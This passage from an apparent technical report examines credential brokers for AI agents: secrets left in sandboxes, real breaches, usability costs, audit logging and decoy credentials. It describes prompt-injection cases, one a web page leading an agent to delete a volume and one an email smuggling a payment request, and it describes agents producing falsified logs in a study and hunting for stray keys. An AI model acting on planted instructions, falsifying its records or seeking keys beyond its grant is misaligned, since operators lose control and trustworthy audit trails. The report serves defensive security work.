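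The agent's identity can be more valuable to a thief than any one session credential. In Hartman's design, the agent identifies itself to the broker with a certificate that lasts one hour by default, while the sample credential for Slack lasts 60 seconds. A thief who copies the certificate and its private key at the start of the hour could request 60 such credentials, one after another. The broker would approve each request automatically as long as it looked routine.

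*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reports a small test of key-bound, short-lived credentials. The researchers built a broker in about 160 lines of Python that checks each credential's signature, holder and restrictions with ordinary code. An agent can pass on a narrower credential but not a broader one. The researchers compared the broker with an ordinary agent runtime without these checks. The broker blocked four attacks that succeeded in the ordinary runtime, including credential theft and reuse, and an attack through a compromised sub-agent (an agent to which another agent has passed part of its work).

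The result shows that the checks stop the attacks the researchers designed them for, but not how well they would work against someone looking for a flaw in the broker.

### Secrets the broker never had

Installing a broker for one set of keys can leave others in the sandbox. Hermes can't broker Amazon keys that sign requests, or the Google Cloud files that programs use to create access tokens, because swapping a placeholder in a header doesn't work for either. Nous Research notes that most developers' laptops have these credentials for unrelated work. The setup program warns about them but doesn't stop. A developer can also share a folder with the sandbox without noticing that it contains a password, and the broker doesn't inspect shared files.

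Agent skills add to the problem when they run outside a sandbox. Chen and colleagues describe how a skill on a user's machine gets access to environment variables, Amazon credential files and the network without requesting a specific credential. Even if the GitHub key is brokered, the skill can still read an unprotected key for the company's cloud account on the same machine.

An audit described in *Caging the Agents* found agents' credentials in shell startup files, `.env` files, and settings files that every user of the machine could read. The paper's design moves the credentials into a separate container beside each agent. That container attaches them to outgoing requests, so the agent's own container doesn't hold any.

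Other secrets are in the data an agent reads for its work. Customers put passwords in support tickets, and engineers paste keys into chat messages. A broker that attaches the credential for the ticket system gives the agent access to every password in the tickets it can read.

Before moving credentials into a broker, an operator should search for existing copies, including in shared folders and business records, and cancel any that nobody needs. Kenney and colleagues also recommend blocking text that looks like a key when a user types it into a chat, and offering a connector instead. Where a broker can't attach a signing key, the operator can at least give the sandbox temporary credentials with few permissions.

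### Breaches at companies that hold other companies' credentials

Moving credentials into a broker makes the broker a more valuable target, as with card vaults and the hardware that checks PINs. Attackers have already stolen credentials in bulk from companies that held them for their customers.

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, held access tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce and other services. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025), describes how attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of customer data between 8 and 18 August 2025. The attackers then searched the data for Amazon keys, passwords and other secrets. Google advised Drift's customers to treat every credential stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

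The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact so far. It also explained that the attackers had entered Salesloft's GitHub account before reaching Drift's Amazon cloud environment, where they obtained the access tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) attributes the move from GitHub to the Amazon environment to Salesloft's practice of keeping deployment secrets in GitHub. Customers who connected Drift to Salesforce had in effect made their own data depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud.

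A similar theft happened ten months later at Klue, a business intelligence provider. In *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, Poireault (2026) reports that an intruder used an old credential to enter Klue's integration systems, took customers' access tokens and copied data from their Salesforce accounts. At least five security companies, including Huntress and Recorded Future, confirmed unauthorised access; they knew about the danger but evidently still depended on a supplier's old credential.

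Drift and Klue were not credential brokers for agents, but they stored the same kind of secret so that they too could act in customers' accounts. AI hosting platforms have had similar incidents. Kenney and colleagues note that Hugging Face disclosed in June 2024 unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications. The disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used all of them.

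### What happened to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is open-source software that passes requests to many AI providers and can hold the keys for all of them. Hartman uses its compromise in March 2026 to illustrate the danger of concentrating credentials in one place. The details of that compromise support the argument less well than the thefts from Drift and Klue do.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the malware searched the machines it was installed on for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, then sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's hosted service and its official Docker image were unaffected. The attackers therefore collected copies of credentials from many machines rather than from a central store of customers' keys, although some of those machines may have been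 LiteLLM gateways holding many keys.

The number of victims is uncertain:

| Source | Time the packages were available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The organisation that runs PyPI published the *Incident Report* (2026), while FutureSearch analysed public download logs. Their download counts differ largely because they cover different lengths of time. Neither count equals the number of victims, because automated systems can download a package many times. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Hartman gives a much higher estimate of 500,000 corporate identities, but he doesn't explain where it came from.

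The attackers also got in through a secret that was too widely accessible. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) write in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM kept long-lived publishing credentials in environment variables that every step of its automated build could read, including a step that ran Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM, which Dholakia and Jaff run, has since begun isolating the steps and replacing the credentials with short-lived ones.

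A month later, LiteLLM had a problem that fits Hartman's argument better. A flaw in the gateway let someone without a key reach its database, which could lead to unauthorised access to the credentials the gateway managed, according to the maintainers' statement in The Hacker News (2026). Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* reports that the first attempt to exploit the flaw came about 36 hours after its disclosure and targeted the tables containing stored provider credentials. The flaw was already present in March, when Dholakia and Jaff reported that their investigation had found no way to attack the gateway without logging in. These reports give no count of affected gateways.

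### One guarded store or many scattered copies

Suppose 700 companies each keep their own keys, and each has a 2% chance of having them stolen in a given year. On average, 14 companies lose their keys each year. If all 700 instead use one shared broker with a 1% annual chance of a complete breach, the average falls to seven. But no company would lose its keys in most years, and a breach would expose all 700 at once.

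In this example, companies that move their keys to a broker but leave the old copies in place are worse off than if they had done nothing. Each company then faces both risks, a combined chance of about 3%, and the average rises to about 21 victims a year.

Nobody has published reliable values for these probabilities, and the shared broker's probability isn't fixed, because attackers will put more effort into a store that holds 700 companies' keys. A specialist can also spend more on defending that store than most customers could, but the Drift and Klue cases suggest that companies holding other people's credentials don't always do so.

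A central store makes recovery easier. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. That was too late to protect the exported data, but it ended the attackers' access to every customer's data at once. When keys are scattered, each owner has to notice the leak and cancel the key, and GitGuardian's retests show that owners often leave old keys working for years.

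Some designs keep the advantages of a broker while reducing what one breach exposes. Fly.io's application stores encrypted secrets that only Tokenizer can decrypt, so a thief who steals data from only one of them can't read the secrets. Services can also refuse a broker's credentials when they arrive from unfamiliar network addresses. Larsen and colleagues list the Tor anonymity network and rented cloud servers among the sources of the Drift attackers' requests, and such a rule would probably have blocked many of those requests. The attackers might have responded by sending them from inside Drift's cloud environment, where they already had access.

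A company can also run its own broker so that a breach elsewhere doesn't expose its keys, but it then has to protect and update that broker. After LiteLLM announced the flaw in its gateway, operators who ran their own copies had about a day and a half to install the fix before the first recorded attack.

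## What brokering costs in usability

A broker changes where a program sends its requests, which certificates it receives and what its keys look like. These changes break some programs, and somebody has to find out why. A few of these problems come with any attempt to keep a secret from the program that uses it, but many depend on how the particular broker works.

### Programs that fail behind a broker

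Some programs check a key's format before using it. Stripe's software library does this, so a generic placeholder such as `vlk_placeholder_…` can cause an error before the program sends anything. Varlock lets developers choose a placeholder with the right format, such as `sk_test_` followed by zeros. Some agents also check the format of their keys when they start, and Docker suggests using its experimental placeholder feature for these instead of the usual `proxy-managed` text. The fix takes little more than a line of configuration per key.

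Programs also have to send their requests to the broker. Many brokers put their address in environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` and rely on each program to read them. GitLab (2021) points out that there is no standard for how programs handle these variables, and one of its customers spent a weekend dealing with the differences. Certificates cause similar trouble because programs keep their lists of trusted certificate authorities in different places.

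Varlock's *Running the proxy* lists what works with its own broker:

| Program or protocol | Works? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| curl, Git and most Python installations | Yes | They follow the standard settings |
| The built-in `fetch` in Node.js before version 24 | No | It ignores the proxy setting and sends the placeholder straight to the service |
| Go programs, such as GitHub's `gh` | On Linux, not on macOS | On macOS they check certificates against the system's own list and reject the broker's |
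| Java tools | No | They ignore both the proxy and certificate settings and need separate configuration |
| gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs | Not for brokered hosts | It requires HTTP/2, and the broker can intercept only HTTP/1.1 |
| WebSockets, which keep a connection open | Not for brokered hosts | The broker can't intercept the switch to this kind of connection |

Better engineering could remove most of these limits. A sandbox can redirect all its traffic to the broker regardless of a program's settings, and Infisical argues that interception at the network level works with any interface the agent uses. Another broker could support HTTP/2. But some programs accept only preset certificates to prevent interception, and these will reject any broker that decrypts their traffic. A tool proxy such as Anthropic's avoids this problem by calling the service itself.

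Stricter brokers can also break existing workflows. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) consider SSH agent forwarding too hard to restrict, so the broker they describe in *CapSeal* logs in over SSH and runs approved commands itself. They accept that developers who rely on forwarding will have to change how they work.

### Requests signed with the secret

Replacing a placeholder doesn't work for services that expect a signature in place of the secret, such as Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

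Suppose a program wants to read `myphoto.jpg` from Amazon's S3 storage service. It has an access key ID, which it sends openly, and a secret access key. The documentation from AWS sets out these steps:

1. The program writes down the request in a fixed order: the method (GET), the path, any parameters, the headers it will sign, the names of those headers, and a hash of the body. The body is empty here, so its hash is the fixed value that begins `e3b0c442`.
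2. It hashes this text. It then writes a second text containing the name of the signing method, the time, the scope and the hash. The scope gives the date, region and service, for example `20220830/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request`.
3. It derives a signing key by applying HMAC, a standard keyed hash, four times. The first round uses "AWS4" plus the secret as its key and the date as its input. Each later round uses the previous result as its key, and the inputs are the region, the service and the text `aws4_request`.
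4. It applies HMAC once more, with the signing key and the second text, to get the signature.
5. It sends the request with a header that contains the access key ID, the scope, the names of the signed headers and the signature.
6. AWS repeats the calculation with its own record of the secret and accepts the request if the signatures match.

In a brokered sandbox, the program signs the request in the same way, but with a placeholder for the secret. The broker could swap in the real access key ID, but the signature would still be wrong and replacing characters can't fix it, so the broker has to compute a new one. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* reads the region and service from the scope, discards the signature and signs the request again with the real secret. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes the same approach for its OpenShell sandboxes. The agent can use Amazon's ordinary libraries,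 and Varlock's plugin also works with other storage services that have adopted Amazon's scheme, such as Cloudflare R2.

Signing again has its own limits. The broker has to receive the whole body before it can hash it, and NVIDIA rejects bodies over 10 MiB in this mode. For larger uploads to S3, it can sign only the headers. Some libraries divide a large upload into chunks and sign each one. Neither Varlock nor NVIDIA can reproduce those signatures, but Aembit, another vendor, says its proxy signs large uploads as they pass through, so the limit isn't inherent. Developers who use Varlock with Amazon's current libraries have to change a setting, because those libraries upload to S3 by default in a format that Varlock blocks.

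Pre-signed links are a harder case. These web addresses contain a signature that lets the recipient download a file without a credential. If the agent creates the link in the sandbox, it signs with the placeholder, and the recipient's request doesn't pass through the broker, so the broker can't correct the signature. Varlock blocks requests that use such links. A broker could create them on request, but the agent would then have a link that works for anyone who copies it.

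Services with other signing schemes need their own code in the broker, which is a lasting cost of supporting them.

### How well models work with stand-ins

A model may also do worse when it can't see the real values. Xia and Park (2026) tested this in *SlotGuard* with a system that sits between an agent's scaffolding and the model provider and hides private values from the provider. SlotGuard isn't a credential broker, and because it trusts the local machine, it doesn't stop a compromised agent from sending data elsewhere.

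SlotGuard replaces file paths, email addresses and similar details with typed placeholders that keep the useful parts. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder. SlotGuard replaces keys and passwords with random values in the same format, because a label such as `API_KEY` can lead a model to treat the credential as missing. When the model outputs a command to run, SlotGuard checks the stand-ins and restores the real values on the local machine.

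Xia and Park gave four models 200 software tasks with the original text, with plain redaction, with ordinary typed placeholders and with SlotGuard:

| Tasks completed with | Llama-3.3-70B | Kimi-K2.6 | gpt-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SlotGuard | 93.5% | 100% | 98% | 89.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 31.5% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 38.5% |
| Plain redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

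The results were similar on 160 items adapted from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work. In these items, the model had to choose the right file. SlotGuard scored between 87.5% and 95.0%, typed placeholders scored between 26.9% and 36.9%, and plain redaction scored zero.

SlotGuard also leaked less than typed placeholders. It removed all 20,814 sensitive characters that the researchers had marked in file paths and other text, and exposed none of 852 planted credentials. Typed placeholders exposed 23.5% of the credentials, which matches the 200 cases in which a credential appeared in separate pieces, all of which leaked. SlotGuard caught these because it records which fragments belong together. However, in a separate set of difficult inputs, it failed to hide the path `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, a usual location for an SSH private key.

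These figures overstate how much a credential broker would hinder an agent. Plain redaction failed largely because the models could no longer name the files they needed, and a broker does not change file names. The study's closest test to brokering used 12 tasks and a small model. SlotGuard completed 10 of the tasks, but only 6 when the researchers removed the realistic stand-ins for keys. Twelve tasks are too few to measure the effect reliably, but the result supports using placeholders that look like keys. The workloads were synthetic or adapted from a benchmark, and the researchers did not try to reconstruct the hidden values from the surrounding text.

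When the real values are restored also matters. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) hid personal details from agents and restored them either during planning or only at the authorised step that needed them. Early restoration left 51.0% of the protected values readable in the text passed along, compared with 1.6% for late restoration. Restoring late lowered the benchmark's helpfulness score by 0.11 points. This is mildly encouraging for brokering, because a broker also restores the value at the last moment.

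### Setting up services and tracing failures

Docker's sandboxes have built-in support for nine services, including GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic, and storing a key for one of them takes a single command. For any other service, the developer has to write a configuration or use an experimental command that needs the host, the variable name and the secret. Docker warns that typing the secret into that command saves it in the shell's history, which creates the kind of stray copy a broker is supposed to eliminate. NVIDIA's users have to turn on signing separately for each AWS address, name the service and sometimes the region, and set rules for what the agent may do there.

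The work continues after setup. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. An agent that starts using another service needs a new entry on the allowlist, and a download can fail because the site has moved its files to a different host. Operators may be tempted to use broad entries, which weaken the protection. Changing a key or the configuration can also interrupt work. If a developer changes a secret that all of Docker's sandboxes share, existing sandboxes can't use the new value until they are rebuilt. Varlock won't run new commands if its configuration has changed since the broker started, in case the agent made the change, so a developer who edits it has to restart the broker.

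When brokering fails, the error can point to the wrong cause. Suppose an agent runs a script that calls Stripe on an old version of Node.js. The script bypasses the broker, sends Stripe the placeholder `sk_test_000…`, and reports an invalid key. The real key is fine, but the developer may waste an hour replacing it. Printing the variable doesn't help, since it contains the placeholder whether or not the broker works. Corvic's misconfigured FRED connector also produced a rejected request, in that case because the vault put a valid key in the wrong place.

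The developer has to look outside the sandbox. Varlock's log records the rule that matched each request and any placeholder the broker left in place. If the script bypassed the broker, the log has no entry, which is a clue for someone who knows to look for it. The agent may also try to fix the problem itself. At PocketOS, an agent that hit a credential mismatch looked for another key, so a badly configured broker could lead an agent to search for stray keys, which is what makes those keys dangerous.

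User studies of brokers are hard to find, but researchers have studied secrets managers, which demand similar work. In *It Should Be Easy but*, Neil, Mungara and colleagues (2025) watched 21 computer science master's students use one of three products for the first time. All 21 stored a secret and retrieved it from the command line, in 11 minutes on average. The next task, passing the secret to a small program when it started, took one command, but three students failed to do it within 30 minutes, and 16 consulted outside sources or tried workarounds. The average was about 16 minutes, counting each failure as 30. Neil and colleagues blamed most of the difficulty on poor documentation. The study barred AI assistants, which might have made both tasks quicker.

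*Pushed by Accident* (2022), a study of how developers handle secrets, suggests that small teams may avoid secrets managers because they take extra work to set up and learn. Dwayne McDaniel of GitGuardian says in DevOps Paradox's *Secrets Management for AI Agents* (2026) that the reason is that companies pay developers to ship quickly, not to reduce risk. Both explanations suggest that developers will also skip a broker that slows them down.

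### Approval prompts that nobody reads

Hartman's broker sends unusual requests to a person, which helps only if the person reads them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem willing to refuse when they have something worth reading.

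Anthropic also arranged a direct test, in which a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them it was about approvals. During each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer would. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was promoting an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

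*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, reports a similar pattern. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will help.

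Prompts are often hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, doesn't show what the script will do. A broker's prompt can be more specific because the broker has the finished request, so the prompt can name the storage volume to be deleted.

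Prompting users less often helps only if the broker still prompts them about the right actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions in which each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one. When the policy prompted only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the policy allowed without a prompt. The fatigue rates were assumptions, so the percentage is only illustrative.

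In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tried to make each answer from the user more useful. For instance, their system lets a user approve file searches in one folder, then asks again only if the agent tries to search elsewhere. On recorded tool calls, it let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's limits. In a 16-person study, participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose a blanket "Always Allow" in the ordinary version.

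However, a past approval is weak evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A broker that turned them into permanent rules could keep applying approvals that a tired user gave by mistake.

Isolation can remove many approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code runs commands in a sandbox without asking. Brokering makes this safer because a command that nobody reviewed can't read the keys. The command can still misuse the keys, so the operator has to keep prompts or firm limits for the most harmful requests.

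### Less key handling, and the delays so far measured

A broker also saves work. If 20 sandboxes each have a copy of a key, someone has to replace 20 copies when the key changes, but with a broker there is only one. NVIDIA's gateway can automatically obtain and renew temporary AWS credentials. With the separate credential containers in *Caging the Agents*, operators likewise don't have to put keys for Anthropic, GitHub, Google Cloud and the project tracker Linear in each agent's container.

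The agent's code can often stay as it is. The command `varlock proxy run -- claude` starts Claude Code with the proxy settings, certificates and placeholders in place, and Varlock can fetch the real secrets from a secrets manager the developer already uses. Brokering may therefore be less trouble than managing the keys by hand when the service is common and the program is compatible.

Researchers have measured the delay for a few systems. Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with direct requests to test servers on the same machine. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured a more elaborate design, which verifies a signed certificate, checks the current state of the system, issues a limited credential and records the result:

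| System | Operation | Typical added delay |
|---|---|---|
| CapSeal | HTTP request | 0.149 ms |
| CapSeal | Command over an SSH connection that is already open | 0.208 ms |
| Sovereign Execution Broker | Change to Kubernetes, which manages containers | 28.2 ms |
| Sovereign Execution Broker | Change to an AWS firewall rule | 136.9 ms |

CapSeal's figures exclude the time needed to reach a broker on another machine and to set up an SSH connection. CapSeal completed every legitimate request in its tests, but these covered only one scripted task for each protocol. SlotGuard's basic rewriting takes about 0.014 ms per turn, while its optional search for sensitive names, which uses a small local model, takes about 742 ms.

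None of these studies measures the hours people spend on setup and repairs or what a broker costs to run, and comparable timings for the commercial products are hard to find. The computing delay is unlikely to deter people, since someone who takes 30 seconds to answer an approval prompt delays the agent about as long as 220 of the slowest operations in the table.

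## What brokering does to audit trails

After an agent deletes something important, someone may need an audit trail, the records that show which agent did it, for which user, with what permission and why. A broker adds a useful record, because every request that uses a brokered credential passes through it. But the outside service can identify the requester only by the credential that the broker attached, so its own log may not show which agent or user was responsible.

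### A record the agent did not write

An agent's scaffolding usually writes the only record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Some of these records also have gaps. The coding agent SWE-agent rejects any model reply that calls several tools at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of the 28 runs in one set.

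A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the one before it, which makes later edits detectable. Dai and colleagues added one to another coding agent, then made the agent leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 more. All 28 false records passed verification, because a hash chain detects only changes made after the agent writes a record.

A second log, kept outside the scaffolding, worked much better. It recorded the messages between the scaffolding and the model, and the processes that ran in the sandbox. The researchers then compared it with the agent's own record. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On a different set of runs, an AI model that read the records without the second log noticed 49% of the alterations.

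A broker's log is also outside the agent's reach, but it contains only requests to services, not the commands that run inside the sandbox. If the broker also attaches the key for the model provider, as Docker's does, it could record the conversation with the model too.

The log's detail depends on the type of broker. A broker that forwards every request can record every request. In the design that Hartman recommends, the agent calls the service directly, so the broker's log can show that it issued a 60-second Slack credential but not how many messages the agent posted with it. Each entry in that design lists the agent, the service, the action and any human approver. The broker writes the entries to storage where it can't change or delete them. To prevent unrecorded credentials, it issues none while the log is unavailable, so a logging failure stops the agents' work.

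A broker that forwards requests can also cut off an agent by refusing its next request, without waiting for the service to cancel the credential. This doesn't undo earlier requests. *Lit Protocol gives an agent a secret it never sees* (2026) quotes one vendor's warning about its own product: "Anything the agent already received stays with the agent."

### One deletion in three logs

Suppose a company's 20 agents share one key for a hosting service, and a broker attaches it. Maria asks an agent to clear out old test storage, and the agent deletes a volume called `vol-77`. These invented log entries describe the deletion:

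| Log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent session | `14:02:11 session=s-318 user=maria tool=delete_volume volume=vol-77 trace=t-9f2` |
| Broker | `14:02:11 sandbox=sb-12 credential=hosting-key DELETE /volumes/vol-77 allowed trace=t-9f2 request=r-5501` |
| Hosting service | `14:02:12 key=company-broker deleted vol-77 request=r-5501` |

The service's log entry doesn't show which of the 20 agents deleted the volume. An investigator can find the matching entry in the broker's log by the request number `r-5501`, which the broker copied from the service's reply. The trace identifier `t-9f2` then leads to the agent's session and to Maria. If the service had also stored `t-9f2`, that one identifier would link all three logs.

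Without shared identifiers, an investigator has to match entries by time and content. That would probably work here, because a volume can be deleted only once. It would fail if several agents had read the same customer record within a second of each other.

The agent shouldn't be the only source of the trace identifier, because a compromised agent could copy one from another session and make its requests appear to come from there. The broker therefore also records the sandbox in its log entry, which it can identify from the connection.

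The Internet-Draft *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common format for such records. The user's software, the agent and the service each keep their own records, all with the same trace identifier, and each record also points to the event that led to it. Separate delegation records show when one agent passes authority to another. In the draft's example, `agent-42` allows `agent-sub-1` to send email for the next 29 minutes. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), without a delegation record, the log records that one agent called an outside service, but not that another agent had given it the task.

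Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a made-up case that shows how much depends on each log. A law firm's document agent may email an attachment to an outsider only if a person has approved the recipient and the file beforehand. An authorisation server records the approvals, and a mail gateway records every delivery. Zhao considers four emails:

- For the first, the agent's log, the server's log and the gateway's log all match, so the email followed the policy.
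- For the second, the agent recorded a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval. The email broke the policy.
- For the third, the agent's entry has no shared identifier, and the server's log for that hour is lost. Nobody can tell whether a person approved the email.
- The fourth is in the gateway's log but missing from the agent's log, although the agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies. The gateway names only an account that people also use, so nobody can tell whether the agent sent the email.

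The fourth email has the same problem as the shared hosting key. Zhao's remedy is for the gateway to record both the account and the program that sent each email.

### Naming both the user and the agent

When an agent uses a shared key, the service can't tell which user it is acting for. With a user's own credential, the service can identify the user but not the agent. For example, if an agent posts in Slack with Alice's access token, Slack's log may show only that Alice posted.

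An access token obtained through token exchange can identify both the user and the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the authorisation server can put the user in a field called `sub` (for subject) and the agent in a field called `act` (for actor). The service can then record that `agent-42` deleted the volume on Maria's behalf.

This helps only if the service accepts such access tokens and copies both names into its log. An ordinary API key has no fields for these names. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reviews the agent platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and concludes that the service an agent calls sees the agent's identity, but not what the user authorised the agent to do.

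The conventions are also unsettled. Kuehlewind and Birkholz write that the user belongs in `sub`, but their sample access token puts the agent there. They describe the field names as provisional, but if a service followed the sample and its auditors followed the text, the auditors would mistake agents for users.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. A company that could do this in nine environments out of ten would not count towards the 28%. The review doesn't describe how the survey chose its respondents, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

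Until more services record both names, a company can create a separate credential at the hosting service for each agent. The service's log then names the agent instead of the whole company. This requires more credentials, but the broker already stores and attaches them, so most of the extra work is in creating and cancelling them.

### Private content and missing entries

Because a broker decrypts requests, it can read the messages, documents and customer records in them. If it logs everything, anyone who gets into the log can read all of this in one place. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend logging a hash of the content and keeping the content itself elsewhere, under stricter control. An investigator with access to both can confirm that the content matches the hash.

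Shared identifiers also reduce privacy. Suppose an agent books a medical appointment and then adds it to a calendar. If both services receive `t-9f2`, the services could compare logs and learn that the two requests belong to one person's task. The company can avoid this by sending each service a different identifier and keeping the list that connects them, but then anyone outside the company needs its help to match the logs.

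The log may also capture the secrets that the broker protects. FRED, for example, requires its key in the web address, so a log of the addresses the broker sends would contain a working key in every line. The broker should therefore log each request before attaching the credential. The log could still contain secrets the broker doesn't manage, such as a password the agent copied from a support ticket.

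Placeholders cause a different problem when they change between sessions. If the log identifies a credential by its placeholder, one key appears under several unrelated names, and an investigator can't easily find every session that used it. The broker should log a fixed name, such as `hosting-key`. Agents need fixed names too. An early draft on agent identity, since adopted by an IETF (2026) working group, requires a unique identifier for each agent, and audit records are meant to depend on that identifier staying the same.

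Requests can bypass the broker, and so be missing from its log, when an agent uses a stray key or a program ignores the proxy settings. Hartman recommends checking the services' own logs for calls that have no match in the broker's. If an agent found an old hosting key in a file and used it to delete `vol-77`, the deletion would appear in the service's log but not the broker's, so the company could tell that a key was in use outside the broker. This check depends on the service providing detailed logs.

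### Accurate entries for a planted instruction

The three log entries for `vol-77` would look the same if Maria had never mentioned the volume and the agent had deleted it on instructions from a web page, or if a misaligned agent had deleted it unprompted. In each case, an approved agent used an approved credential for a permitted operation.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes such a failure across several agents. A user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains a planted request for a payment. The first agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through, and nothing the payment service receives shows that the instruction came from an email.

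Signing every step can prove which key approved a request, but not that a person wanted that particular payment. Asking a person to approve each payment would give better evidence, although Zhao points out that an approval record doesn't show what the person understood.

To find the cause, an investigator needs to know what the agent read before it acted. If the session log shows that the agent opened a page containing the words "delete vol-77" just before the deletion, prompt injection is the likely explanation. But the order of events doesn't prove that the page caused the deletion, and the session log comes from the agent's scaffolding and has the weaknesses that Dai and colleagues found. A log of model traffic kept outside the sandbox would at least confirm that the text reached the model.

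### Decoy credentials as an alarm

A decoy credential is a fake that nobody has a legitimate reason to use or disclose, so an alarm on one is evidence that something is wrong, whether an outsider or the agent is responsible. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested decoys as one of three ways to detect agents leaking credentials.

The decoys were meant to be convincing, so they were generated from counts of which characters tend to follow each other in each type of credential, with random noise added to the counts. The decoys were placed in the context window, and a program searched the model's output for them.

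The chance of catching a thief depends on how many real credentials are mixed in with the decoys. If the model can see *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and an attacker takes one at random, the probability of an alarm is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*),

where *β* is the chance that the program misses a leaked decoy. With one real credential, four decoys and a 1% miss rate, this gives 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. Chauhan and Revankar call the formula a simple modelling assumption, and it fails if the attacker can tell which credential is real.

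Brokering keeps real credentials out of the context window, so *m* is zero and the probability rises to 99%. The attacker might take a placeholder instead of a decoy, but the program can search for placeholders too.

The second detector looks for signs of credential access in the model's internal activations before it writes any output. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. The third detector estimates how much each reply reveals and adds up the estimates over a conversation. On attacks that took a single turn, the researchers reported these results:

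| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys alone | 30% | 0% |
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Decoys and running total | 71% | 0.8% |
| Internal activations alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| All three detectors | 94% | 1.8% |

In a separate test, the program recognised 99% of leaked decoys, so the 30% probably reflects attacks that leaked no decoy or disguised it, for example by encoding it. The researchers also wrote 50 artificial conversations in which an attacker extracted a credential a little at a time over 20 turns. Decoys detected 6% of these slow leaks, and the running total detected 90%. The researchers call these results preliminary because the test set is small and their own.

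Decoys are still useful because they raise so few false alarms. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 prompts, the full system would detect 94 of the 100 attacks, but it would also raise about 1,800 false alarms, so only one alarm in 20 would be real. The decoys would catch 30 attacks, and staff could investigate every alarm. (The false alarm rates come from 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true rate for decoys may be slightly above zero.)

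The study did not cover credentials in tool requests, where agents mostly use them. A broker can help by searching outgoing requests for decoys. If each sandbox has its own decoys, an alarm also identifies the sandbox where the leak started. But decoys won't trigger an alarm when an agent uses its brokered credential to delete a repository.

### What the card industry and six national cybersecurity agencies ask for

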